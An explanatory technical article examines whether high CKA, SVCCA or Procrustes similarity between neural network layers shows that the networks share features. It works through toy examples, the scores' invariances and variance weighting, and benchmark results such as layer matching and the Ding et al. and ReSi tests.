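# Whether high CKA or Procrustes similarity means that two networks share features

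## What the scores compare, and what "the same features" can mean

An artificial neural network passes each input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. Two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights are usually about equally accurate, and researchers want to know whether they are also similar internally. A common method is to give both networks the same inputs, record the activations of one layer in each, and compute a score for how similar the activations are. Widely used scores include SVCCA (a form of canonical correlation analysis, or CCA), centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the orthogonal Procrustes distance.

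Suppose two image classifiers get a CKA of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone concludes that they learned the same features, so that both detect the same edges, colours and textures. According to *The Platonic Defense* (2026), CKA has become a standard tool for testing whether independently trained models converge on a common internal organization, and the literature disagrees about what a high value means. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) says that a CKA of 1 indicates that "the two models have captured identical representations". *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) says that "CKA does not imply feature similarity", because two layers can have a high CKA while encoding different features. Which reading is right depends on what goes into the score and on which of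 several meanings "the same features" has.

### From activations to a score

Suppose network A has a layer with two neurons. Neuron 1 responds to edges and neuron 2 to colour. A researcher compares two networks on a set of inputs called the probe set, which here contains four images: a blank one, one with an edge, one with a patch of colour, and one with a coloured edge.

The activation matrix has one row per input and one column per neuron. Before comparing networks, researchers centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean. If each neuron of network A outputs 2 when its property is present and 0 otherwise, centring turns these values into 1 and −1. A second network, B, represents the same two properties, edge and colour, but each of its neurons combines both. Neuron 1 adds edge and colour, and neuron 2 subtracts edge from colour. Both divide the result by √2 to keep the overall scale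 the same.

| Image | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Edge only | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Colour only | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Coloured edge | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

No column of A equals a column of B, but CKA compares the networks' Gram matrices, which are tables of the inner products between every pair of inputs. The inner product of two images is the product of their activations on each neuron, summed over all neurons. In network A, every image has an inner product of 2 with itself. The inner product is −2 between the blank image and the coloured edge, −2 between the edge-only and colour-only images, and 0 for all other pairs. Network B has the same sixteen inner products. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices, so it is 1 here. Because a Gram matrix has one row and one column per input,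 however many neurons the layer has, CKA can compare a narrow network with a wide one.

The two Gram matrices are equal because B is a rotated copy of A. If each image is plotted as a point with its activations as coordinates, B's four points are A's four points turned by 45 degrees. A rotation multiplies the activation matrix X by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity, so the Gram matrix XXᵀ becomes XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. (Mirror reflections satisfy the same condition, and "rotation" will include them from here on.) A rotation therefore preserves all distances and inner products between the points, which together make up the layer's representational geometry. The Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two normalised activation matrices after the best rotation of one onto the other, so it is 0 for A and B.

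*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a score as invariant to a group of transformations if applying any of them to either activation matrix leaves the score unchanged. Two matrices that differ only by such a transformation therefore get the same score as two identical matrices. Reordering the neurons of a layer is a special case of rotation. In *Model Merging* (2026), reordering the neurons of five ResNet20 image classifiers into a common order left their CKA exactly the same but significantly reduced the plain Euclidean distance between their activations. CCA is invariant to rotations and also to stretching some directions of activation space and shrinking others.

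The probe set also limits the comparison. If none of the images contained colour, network A's colour column would be constant, centring would turn it into zeros, and the score would carry no information about colour.

### Why researchers compare geometry instead of neurons

The idea of comparing distances came out of a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Paul Churchland had proposed that nearness between activation patterns captures similarity of meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that we could never establish whether two systems have the same space of meanings, because we would first need to know that the dimensions of the two spaces mean the same thing. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions do not need to match, and that two networks represent their inputs in the same way if the distances among one network's activation patterns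 match those among the other's. Cluster diagrams show which inputs a network groups together, but people can only compare them by eye. To get a number instead, Laakso and Cottrell computed the distance between the activation patterns for every pair of inputs in each network and correlated the two lists of distances.

They tried this on networks with three hidden neurons, which learned to sort measurements of coloured samples into five colour categories. They trained five networks on each of four numerical encodings of the measurements. The correlation between networks with the same encoding was always above 0.87, and across three of the encodings it was above 0.8. Some of that agreement probably came from the data, because those three encodings already correlated with one another at about 0.6 or more before any network had processed them.

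Neuroscientists had a similar problem. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to test computer models against brain recordings, but nobody knew which unit of a model should correspond to which recorded cell or patch of brain tissue. Comparing geometry removes the need for such a pairing. The drawback is that representational geometry, as Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) define it in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, is a summary that "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons".

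In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of one image classifier from different random starting weights, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They asked whether the copies had learned largely the same features or very different ones that performed equally well. Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts in another network and some had none. In other cases, small groups of neurons spanned the same subspace although the individual neurons within it differed. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reported a similar search that found almost no matching single neurons or small sets of neurons.

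In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for neural networks and judged it by whether it could match each layer of one network to the corresponding layer of another. A score can pass this test without showing anything about particular features. They call measuring similarity between learned representations "an ill-defined problem" because it is unclear which aspects of the representations a score should focus on.

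### Why the neuron axes can still matter

Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting a score that rotation does not change. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a score should at least not depend on it. Also, if the initial weights have no preferred direction, training on rotated activations is statistically equivalent to training on the original ones. This second reason is about the weights applied to the layer's activations. It does not show that a network is equally likely to end up with A's clean neurons or B's mixed ones, because most layers also apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which treats the neuron axes differently from other directions.

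The ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces every negative number with zero. When it is applied to network A's centred values, the four images in the table above become (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are all different. In network B, the blank image and the edge-only image both become (0, 0), so a later layer that receives only these values cannot distinguish them. The two layers therefore carry different information after the ReLU, although their CKA before it was 1. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows more generally that the only linear maps that can be moved from one side of a ReLU to the other are those that reorder the neurons and rescale each one separately. A 45-degree rotation is not a map of this kind.

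*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. The neurons of convolutional networks have one. The residual stream of a transformer (the running sum of activations that its layers read from and add to) does not, because one can transform that space and undo the transformation in the weights that follow without changing the model. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons, but they often do not. When they do, as in network A, a rotation destroys the alignment but leaves CKA unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues make the same point about word representations whose axes have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", where it makes no sense to treat two representations as equivalent up to rotation.

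### Five senses of sharing features

A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents. This definition is loose, but Elhage and colleagues found it hard to do better. They considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". They also considered counting only properties that humans understand, but that would exclude anything useful that a network discovers before people do. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The choice of definition matters for comparisons because, if every mixture counts as a feature, networks A and B trivially share all of theirs.

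One can mean at least five things by saying that two networks share features, and each has its own test.

| Sense | What the networks have in common | Test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Shared neurons | The same neurons, perhaps in another order | Pair the neurons one to one and check that the activations of each pair correlate strongly |
| (b) Shared directions | The same linear functions of the activations, whichever neurons carry them | For a feature in one network, look for a weighted sum of neurons in the other that gives the same value on every input |
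| (c) Shared dictionary | The same list of sparse features, possibly longer than the list of neurons | Estimate the list for each network and match the entries that are active on the same inputs |
| (d) Shared decodable information | The same properties, available to a linear readout | Train a linear classifier for a property on each network and compare accuracy on new inputs |
| (e) Shared use | The same features in the computation that leads to the output | Remove a feature from each network and compare how the outputs change |

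Networks A and B share directions but not neurons. A's edge neuron correlates at only 0.71 with the better of its two possible partners in B, but subtracting B's second neuron from its first and dividing by √2 gives A's edge neuron exactly. Real networks can behave this way too, as far as an alignment can show. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, trained a ResNet-18 image classifier from different random seeds and measured how much of the variation in a single activation dimension reappeared under another seed. The share was 0.003, but after they fitted a Procrustes rotation on half of the test images, it rose to 0.813 on the other half. This is good evidence for shared directions, but it doesn't settle whether the networks share neurons, since reordering the neurons is also a rotation and could produce the same jump.

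Sharing a dictionary is a further claim, because a layer can hold more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, the two-neuron layer could also represent texture if edge, colour and texture had directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this arrangement. When only one feature is active, the other two directions pick up a false signal of minus one half, which a ReLU removes, so the readout is exact. When all three are equally active, they cancel, and the activations are the same as for an image with none of them. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, i.e. rarely active together. Shi and colleagues also distinguish superposition from the mixing in network B, where every neuron responds to both features but the feature directions are still at right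 angles, so a rotation can restore neurons that each respond to one feature.

To estimate the features of a real layer, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to rewrite each activation pattern as a combination of a few active elements from a large dictionary. More than one dictionary can fit the same activations. For example, network A's original activations (the 0s and 2s) can be rewritten with two elements, edge and colour, or with three, plain edge, plain colour and coloured edge. The three-element version has only one active element per image, so a procedure that rewards sparsity could well select it. Dictionaries also vary between training runs in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), some elements rarely reappeared when the autoencoder started from another random seed, although the subspaces they spanned did. So a mismatch between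 two dictionaries may be due more to the autoencoders than to the networks.

Sharing decodable information is in one respect a weaker requirement than sharing directions. Suppose that A's edge neuron responds equally to faint and sharp edges, while in a network C the response grows with sharpness. A linear classifier with a suitable threshold detects edges in both, but no weighted sum of C's neurons reproduces A's flat response. In another respect it is a stricter requirement, because two networks could share features and still score poorly on a linear test of them. Shi and colleagues consider two features that push a single neuron in opposite directions. The best linear readout recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, whereas a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of it once they are rare enough.

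Shared use does not follow from any of the other four. Suppose network A has a twin with identical activations in this layer. A's next layer uses only the edge neuron to decide whether an image shows a cup, while the twin's next layer uses only colour. The two networks share neurons, directions, dictionary and decodable information, but they fail on different images. No score computed from this layer could detect the difference, because the activation matrix does not include the weights that read the layer. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring a common mechanism from similar geometry could explain some of the contradictory findings in comparisons between primate vision and deep networks.

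## Computing SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance, and choosing between them

SVCCA, CKA and the Procrustes distance all compare the same two activation matrices, but they can give very different values for the same pair of networks. They differ mostly because they weight the directions of activation space differently.

Three signals each equal 1 on two of four images and −1 on the other two. Signal s1 is 1 on images 1 and 2, s2 is 1 on images 1 and 3, and s3 is 1 on images 1 and 4. The signals are uncorrelated, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Two new networks, again called A and B, have two neurons each. Network A's neurons carry 2·s1 and s2, and network B's carry 2·s1 and s3. If the signals stand for edges, colour and texture, both networks represent edges strongly, but A also represents colour and B also represents texture, so half of their features differ.

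| Image | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

In the formulas below, X is A's activation matrix, Y is B's, and n is the number of inputs. ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm of a matrix M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### CCA, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

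Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate most strongly over the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The next pair of sums has the highest correlation possible among sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and this continues until the narrower network has no directions left. Software gets all the correlations in one step. It computes an orthonormal basis U for the columns of X (uncorrelated columns of length 1 that span the same space) and a basis V for the columns of Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of UᵀV. The usual summaries, with p the width of the narrower network, are

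mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p = ‖UᵀV‖² / p

In the example, both networks carry s1, so ρ₁ is 1. The remaining signal is s2 in one network and s3 in the other, so ρ₂ is 0. Both summaries are 0.50.

An invertible linear map of the neurons does not change the space that the columns span, so CCA is invariant to all such maps. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA in 2017, thought this desirable because the weights of the next layer can undo any such map. But they also thought that activations contain noise, which CCA would count as fully as signal. SVCCA therefore removes the low-variance directions first, in these steps, as Klabunde and colleagues set them out in their survey:

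1. Centre the columns of X and Y.
2. Compute the principal components of each matrix, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much variance they carry, and keep the largest until they explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%.
3. Run CCA on the components that remain.
4. Average the canonical correlations.

The SVCCA score depends on the variance threshold. In network A, s1 carries 80% of the variance and s2 carries 20%, and B has the same split. A 99% threshold keeps both components, so SVCCA is 0.50. An 80% threshold would keep only s1 in each network, and SVCCA would be 1. SVCCA is invariant to rotation and to rescaling the whole matrix, but a map that stretches some directions more than others can change which components step 2 keeps.

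Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps every direction and takes a weighted average of the canonical correlations. Each correlation ρᵢ has a matching weighted sum of A's neurons, scaled to length 1. The weight of ρᵢ is the sum of the absolute inner products between this vector and each neuron's activations, which measures how strongly the vector is present in A's original activations. In the example, the weights of s1 and s2 are in the ratio 2 to 1, so PWCCA is 2/3, or 0.67.

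The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two networks can change PWCCA. The weights also depend on the neuron axes, because a rotation changes the sum of absolute values. Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms of the sum, so it should leave PWCCA unchanged, although Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as not invariant to reordering in their invariance table. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the R² of a linear regression that predicts A's neurons from B's. That R² is 0.80 here.

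### Why CCA breaks down on wide layers

A score that is invariant to every invertible linear map can fail to distinguish between layers with many neurons. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any such score gives the same result for all full-rank activation matrices with at least as many neurons as inputs.

To prove this, suppose X and Y each have n rows, p ≥ n columns and rank n. Adding rows to X that span the directions its rows miss gives a square invertible matrix X′, and doing the same to Y gives Y′. The matrix M = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XM = Y. The score does not change when XM replaces X, so for any third matrix Z, the score between X and Z equals the score between Y and Z. Setting Z = Y shows that the score between X and Y equals the score between Y and itself. Centring lowers the maximum rank to n − 1, so for centred matrices of that rank the same result holds from n − 1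 neurons.

Convolutional networks easily reach this limit. One image classifier in the same paper has 96 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions in its first layers, or 98,304 activations per image. Its dataset, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), has 50,000 training images. If the activations have full rank, mean CCA between two such layers is 1 whatever the networks learned, even if they are untrained.

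The theorem doesn't strictly apply to SVCCA, because dropping components lowers the rank, but the problem persists in practice. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared brain recordings from people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. They left out SVCCA and PWCCA because the large number of recorded brain locations relative to images had systematically inflated both scores.

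### Linear CKA

Written out, the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, is

CKA = sum of entries of (XXᵀ ∘ YYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

where ∘ is the entry-by-entry product. The Gram matrices of the example have these entries:

| Pair of images | Inner product in A | Inner product in B |
|---|---|---|
| Any image with itself | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | −3 | −5 |
| 1 and 4 | −5 | −3 |
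| 2 and 3 | −5 | −3 |
| 2 and 4 | −3 | −5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 |

The four diagonal products add up to 100. The off-diagonal products, which count each pair of different images twice, add up to 156, so the numerator is 256. The squared entries of each Gram matrix add up to 272, so each norm is √272. CKA is therefore 256/272 = 16/17, or about 0.94.

The same number comes out of a second formula, which uses inner products between neurons instead of inputs:

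CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here XᵀY is, up to a constant, the cross-covariance matrix, with one entry for each pair of neurons, one from A and one from B. In the example its only non-zero entry is 16, for the two neurons that carry s1. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 16 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so CKA is 16² / (16² + 4²), again 256/272. The formulas agree because the summed products of the Gram entries always equal the summed squares of the inner products between neurons. So CKA, usually described as a comparison of geometry, also adds up squared covariances over all pairs of neurons, without matching any of them.

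The choice of formula depends on how much memory and computation each needs. With 10,000 inputs and 512 neurons per layer, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries and XᵀY has about 262,000. The Gram matrix is smaller when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs.

Linear CKA is invariant to rotations and to rescaling a whole matrix, but not to invertible linear maps in general. Its numerator is, up to a constant, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two variables are independent. Dividing by the norms removes the dependence on scale. Linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier described in 1976. When there are few inputs, CKA is above 0 even for unrelated activations, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a debiased version that removes this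 inflation.

RBF CKA replaces the inner products with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' activations. The parameter σ, usually a fraction of the median distance, sets how much small distances count relative to large ones.

### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

The best rotation of one matrix onto the other is the orthogonal matrix Q that makes ‖XQ − Y‖ as small as possible. Expanding the square gives

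‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·trace(YᵀXQ)

Only the last term depends on Q, so the best rotation is the one that makes the trace largest. With the singular value decomposition XᵀY = LΣRᵀ, this is Q = LRᵀ, and the trace is then the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. That sum is called the nuclear norm. The procedure is therefore:

1. Centre the columns of X and Y and divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm.
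2. Compute the singular values of XᵀY and add them up. The sum is the Procrustes similarity, between 0 and 1.
3. The squared distance is 2 − 2 × similarity.

In the example, ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are both 20, and the singular values of XᵀY before normalisation are 16 and 0. The similarity is therefore 16/20 = 0.80, and the squared distance is 0.40. That distance comes from s2, which carries 0.20 of A's total after normalisation, and s3, which carries 0.20 of B's. No rotation can bring s2 and s3 closer because they are uncorrelated.

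Because of step 1, overall scale does not affect the similarity or the distance. Papers report Procrustes results in different forms, so published numbers are hard to compare. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the squared distance, while the survey by Klabunde and colleagues uses its square root, which is 0.63 in the example. Wu and colleagues fit the rotation on part of the inputs and reported the average correlation between neurons on the rest. A formula copied from a paper may also have its matrices the wrong way round. Ding and colleagues put neurons in rows, but their printed formula transposes the wrong factor for that layout. The singular values needed are always those of the matrix with a row for each neuron of one network and a column for each neuron of the other.

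If the two layers have different widths, one can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros, or compute the nuclear norm of XᵀY directly, since XᵀY need not be square. The unsquared Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which linear CKA does not, so it is the safer choice for clustering many networks by similarity.

### How each score weights directions by variance

In the example, CCA was 0.50, PWCCA was 0.67, Procrustes similarity was 0.80 and CKA was 0.94. The networks share one of their two signals, and only CCA equals that fraction. The other scores are higher because the shared signal has the larger variance.

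Kornblith and colleagues made the weighting explicit by writing both CCA and CKA in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ be the i-th principal component of X, scaled to unit length, with λᵢ proportional to its variance, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Mean squared CCA is the sum of ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² over all pairs of components, divided by p. Linear CKA is the same sum with each term multiplied by λᵢμⱼ, divided by √(Σλᵢ²)·√(Σμⱼ²). CCA therefore gives matches equal weight regardless of the components' variances, while CKA weights each match by the product of the two variances. For s1 that product is 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 1 for a unit-variance signal.

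Procrustes lies in between. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), CKA depends on the squared singular values of XᵀY and Procrustes on the singular values themselves, so s1 has a weight of 16 in CKA and 4 in Procrustes. A CKA near the top of the scale also guarantees a high Procrustes similarity. The table shows the effect of changing the shared signal's amplitude relative to the unshared signal's in the example.

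| Amplitude of the shared signal | Mean CCA | PWCCA | Procrustes similarity | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of the unshared signal | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twice | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Three times | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The networks share one feature of two in every row. CKA ranges from 0.06 to 0.99, depending only on which feature is louder.

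CCA can be modified by adding a penalty κ that discounts low-variance directions. With suitable normalisation, the resulting score changes continuously from mean squared CCA at κ = 0, when the layers have equal width, towards linear CKA as κ grows. In the example (with variances of 4 and 1), the score is 0.50 at κ = 0, 0.72 at κ = 1, and 0.94 in the limit. Choosing between CCA and CKA therefore means choosing how much to discount low-variance directions.

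| Score | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by uniform rescaling | Unchanged by any invertible linear map | Weight of a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Equal for all |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the same subspace survives truncation | Equal for those kept, none for the rest |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No | Grows with its amplitude in one of the networks |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Product of the variances in both networks |
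| Procrustes (normalised) | Yes | Yes | No | Product of the standard deviations in both networks |

Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity score should give more weight to high-variance directions. Gradient descent learns fastest along the high-variance directions of its input, and networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components. A measure that ignores variance would give the same score to two networks that match only in their large components and two that match only in their small ones.

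"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (Kornblith et al., 2019) also measured how far the agreement extends between two CIFAR-10 networks. For each principal component of one network, it tested whether the other network's Gram matrix acted on that component in a similar way. This held only for the largest components. In the final pooling layer, which has 64 neurons, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA in that layer is thus evidence of agreement on roughly ten directions out of 64, and those may be little more than the class labels.

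Variance is also a poor guide to how much a feature matters. A feature that switches on for 1% of inputs has about one twenty-fifth of the variance of an equally strong feature that switches on for half of them, so a match on it contributes less than 1/600 as much to CKA. Superposition allows a network to store rare features in large numbers.

### The layer-matching check

There is no formula for choosing between the weightings, so researchers have tested the scores on networks for which they think they know the right answer. Kornblith and colleagues proposed the check that did most to establish CKA. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For every layer of one copy, they found the highest-scoring layer in another copy and counted how often it was at the same depth. They excluded the output layer, so random guessing among the other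 nine would be right about 11% of the time.

| Score | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9% |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without its normalisation) | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, by choice of σ | 80.6% to 99.3% |

The SVCCA figures use the 99% threshold, and none of the other thresholds tested showed the layer structure. HSIC and CKA give different results only because CKA divides by the norms.

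CKA's advantage did not carry over to Transformers. The same paper repeated the check on ten Transformer encoders that translate English into German, using activations for 75,804 word tokens. All the scores did far better than chance. On activations taken straight after the attention or feed-forward operation, PWCCA matched 96.1% of the layers and linear CKA 86.0%. After the residual connection, mean squared CCA matched 95.2% and linear CKA 73.6%. The likely reason is that there were many more inputs than neurons and every layer had the same width, so CCA's weakness on wide layers did not matter. The 99.3% result therefore applies to convolutional networks of uneven width and does not prove that CKA is the better score in general.

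Even a perfect result on this check would be weak evidence that two networks share features. The check requires only that the layer at the same depth score higher than the other layers, so a score of 0.5 passes if the others are at 0.4. Networks A and B in the example would pass as long as every other pairing of their layers had a CKA below 0.94, although one represents colour and the other texture. Layers at the same depth can also resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with particular features, such as how much of the image each neuron covers or how close the layer is to the class labels.

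The check also assumes that networks trained from different random seeds are similar at corresponding layers. This was plausible in 2019, when researchers used the check to rule out similarity measures that gave lower scores to corresponding layers of two such networks than to distant layers of the same network. Later tests on language models made the assumption less plausible.

### Tests against what the networks can do

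Ding and colleagues evaluated similarity scores using the function of layers instead of their position. They argued that a good score should change when something that affects the network's behaviour changes (sensitivity) and stay the same otherwise (specificity). They began with two simple tests on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

The specificity test compared copies of BERT trained from different seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 in one copy was further from layer 7 in the other copy than from any layer in its own network, so the seed had a larger effect than depth. CKA did much better, since it gave a smaller distance between the two copies of layer 7 than between layers 4 and 7 of a single network. Procrustes distinguished layers only when they were at least four or five apart.

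For the sensitivity test, the researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until its distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. To measure the effect of the deletions, they trained a linear classifier on the remaining activations to tell positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and chance is 50%.

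| Score | Components deleted before the change exceeds seed variation | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

So by CKA, a version of the layer with only about 23 of its 768 components was as close to the original as a second trained copy of BERT, even though much of the information about sentiment was gone. This is the same weighting as in the example above, but in a real model.

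The main experiments turned this idea into a benchmark. For each set of networks, the researchers took the most accurate one as a reference. They measured every other network's distance from it using the score, along with the difference in accuracy on some task, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score ranks the networks in the same order as their accuracy.

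| What varied between networks | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Sentiment classification | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment classification | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences built to defeat shallow word-overlap rules | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
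| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences about numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed of image classifiers | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The dash marks a score that could not be computed because the layers had more neurons than there were images. In the language tests, Procrustes was never the worst of the three measures and had the highest average, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. CKA and Procrustes were level on the image tests. These results support Procrustes for its consistency, but they do not show that it clearly beat CKA.

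The third row shows a problem with the layer-matching check. Copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had similar accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on the difficult sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Some of the difference that PWCCA and Procrustes measured between seeds was therefore real, but the check counts low similarity between seeds as an error. In the last three rows, networks differed mainly in how they handled unusual inputs, and none of the scores predicted the difference well.

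### Newer benchmarks

More recent benchmarks cover many more scores, and no score is clearly the best any longer. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures that process images, text or graphs. Two of its six tests check whether a score tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use groups of networks that differ by design, for example because one group trained on correct labels and another on random ones, and check whether a score rates networks in the same group as more similar than networks from different groups.

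Across all tests, linear CKA ranked first on language models but eighth on image models and eleventh on graph models. Procrustes was consistently in the top half but never first. Ding and colleagues had also found it consistent, but these tests did not confirm their finding that it was slightly better than CKA on language models. SVCCA did not stand out in any domain. The best measure for image models was a rarely used one, the overlap between each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks.

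One of the tests comes closer to measuring shared features than anything described so far. The researchers added an artificial cue to the training inputs that always, sometimes or never revealed the label, to control how much each group of networks would rely on it. They then rated how well each similarity measure separated the groups, with 1 meaning perfect separation. For ResNet18 image classifiers, CKA and Procrustes both reached 1.00 and SVCCA only 0.55. For BERT on film reviews, CKA reached 0.38, Procrustes 0.43, and the best of the 24 measures only 0.64. So a measure that ranks first on language models overall can still do badly at distinguishing language models that rely on different cues. The perfect result for images shows only that networks relying on the same cue had higher similarity scores than networks that did not. It doesn't establish how high a score has to be before one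 can infer a shared cue.

Klabunde and colleagues also found that normalisation can matter as much as the choice of score. Their benchmark includes two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in that one first divides each matrix by its norm. In the BERT test with random labels, the normalised version reached 0.49 and the other 0.86. A plausible explanation is that memorising random labels changes the overall size of the activations, and normalisation removes that difference.

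Wu and colleagues compared similarity scores on 35 image models, all trained on the same ImageNet data. They grouped the models into families by architecture and by whether training used labels, then measured how well each score separated pairs within a family from pairs across families. Their measure, d′, is the difference between the average similarity within families and the average across families, divided by the typical spread.

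| Score | d′ between families |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of single neurons | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two networks' lists of pairwise distances, scores almost the same as CKA because the two are mathematically equivalent with suitable centring. The scores that fit a map from one network to the other rank lower, and their separation falls as the map becomes more flexible, from reordering neurons to rotations to arbitrary linear maps.

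This ranking helps someone who wants to sort models by family, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether two models share features. If a convolutional network and a Transformer represented the same properties with different variances, a score that rated them as similar would be right about the features but would rank lower for it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether CCA and regression separate families weakly because the families have converged on the same linearly readable information or because these scores have technical limitations.

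### Which score to use

Based on these tests, CCA and its variants are unsuitable unless there are many more inputs than neurons, which leaves CKA and Procrustes for most convolutional layers. Computing both takes little compute, and a CKA well above the Procrustes similarity indicates that the networks agree mainly in a few high-variance directions. When inputs are plentiful, adding mean CCA shows how much they also agree in the low-variance directions, as in the example with values of 0.94, 0.80 and 0.50. A report should state the centring, the normalisation, the SVCCA threshold and whether a Procrustes value is a similarity, a distance or a squared distance, since each of these can change the number.

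The choice of score may still matter less than the choice of inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, studied 27 representations of speech, including trained models, untrained models and simple sound spectra. Acoustic measurements of the recordings show how a language's vowels should be arranged relative to one another, so the researchers could test how well each representation reproduced that arrangement in fifteen languages. Representational similarity analysis, CKA and Procrustes all gave trained models an advantage over the spectra, and the advantages were of the same order of magnitude once the researchers had put each score on its own scale.

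The scores needed rescaling because the gap between an untrained network and a perfect match was 0.50 on one score, 0.33 on another and 0.17 on the third. A difference of 0.05 between two models therefore means something different on each score.

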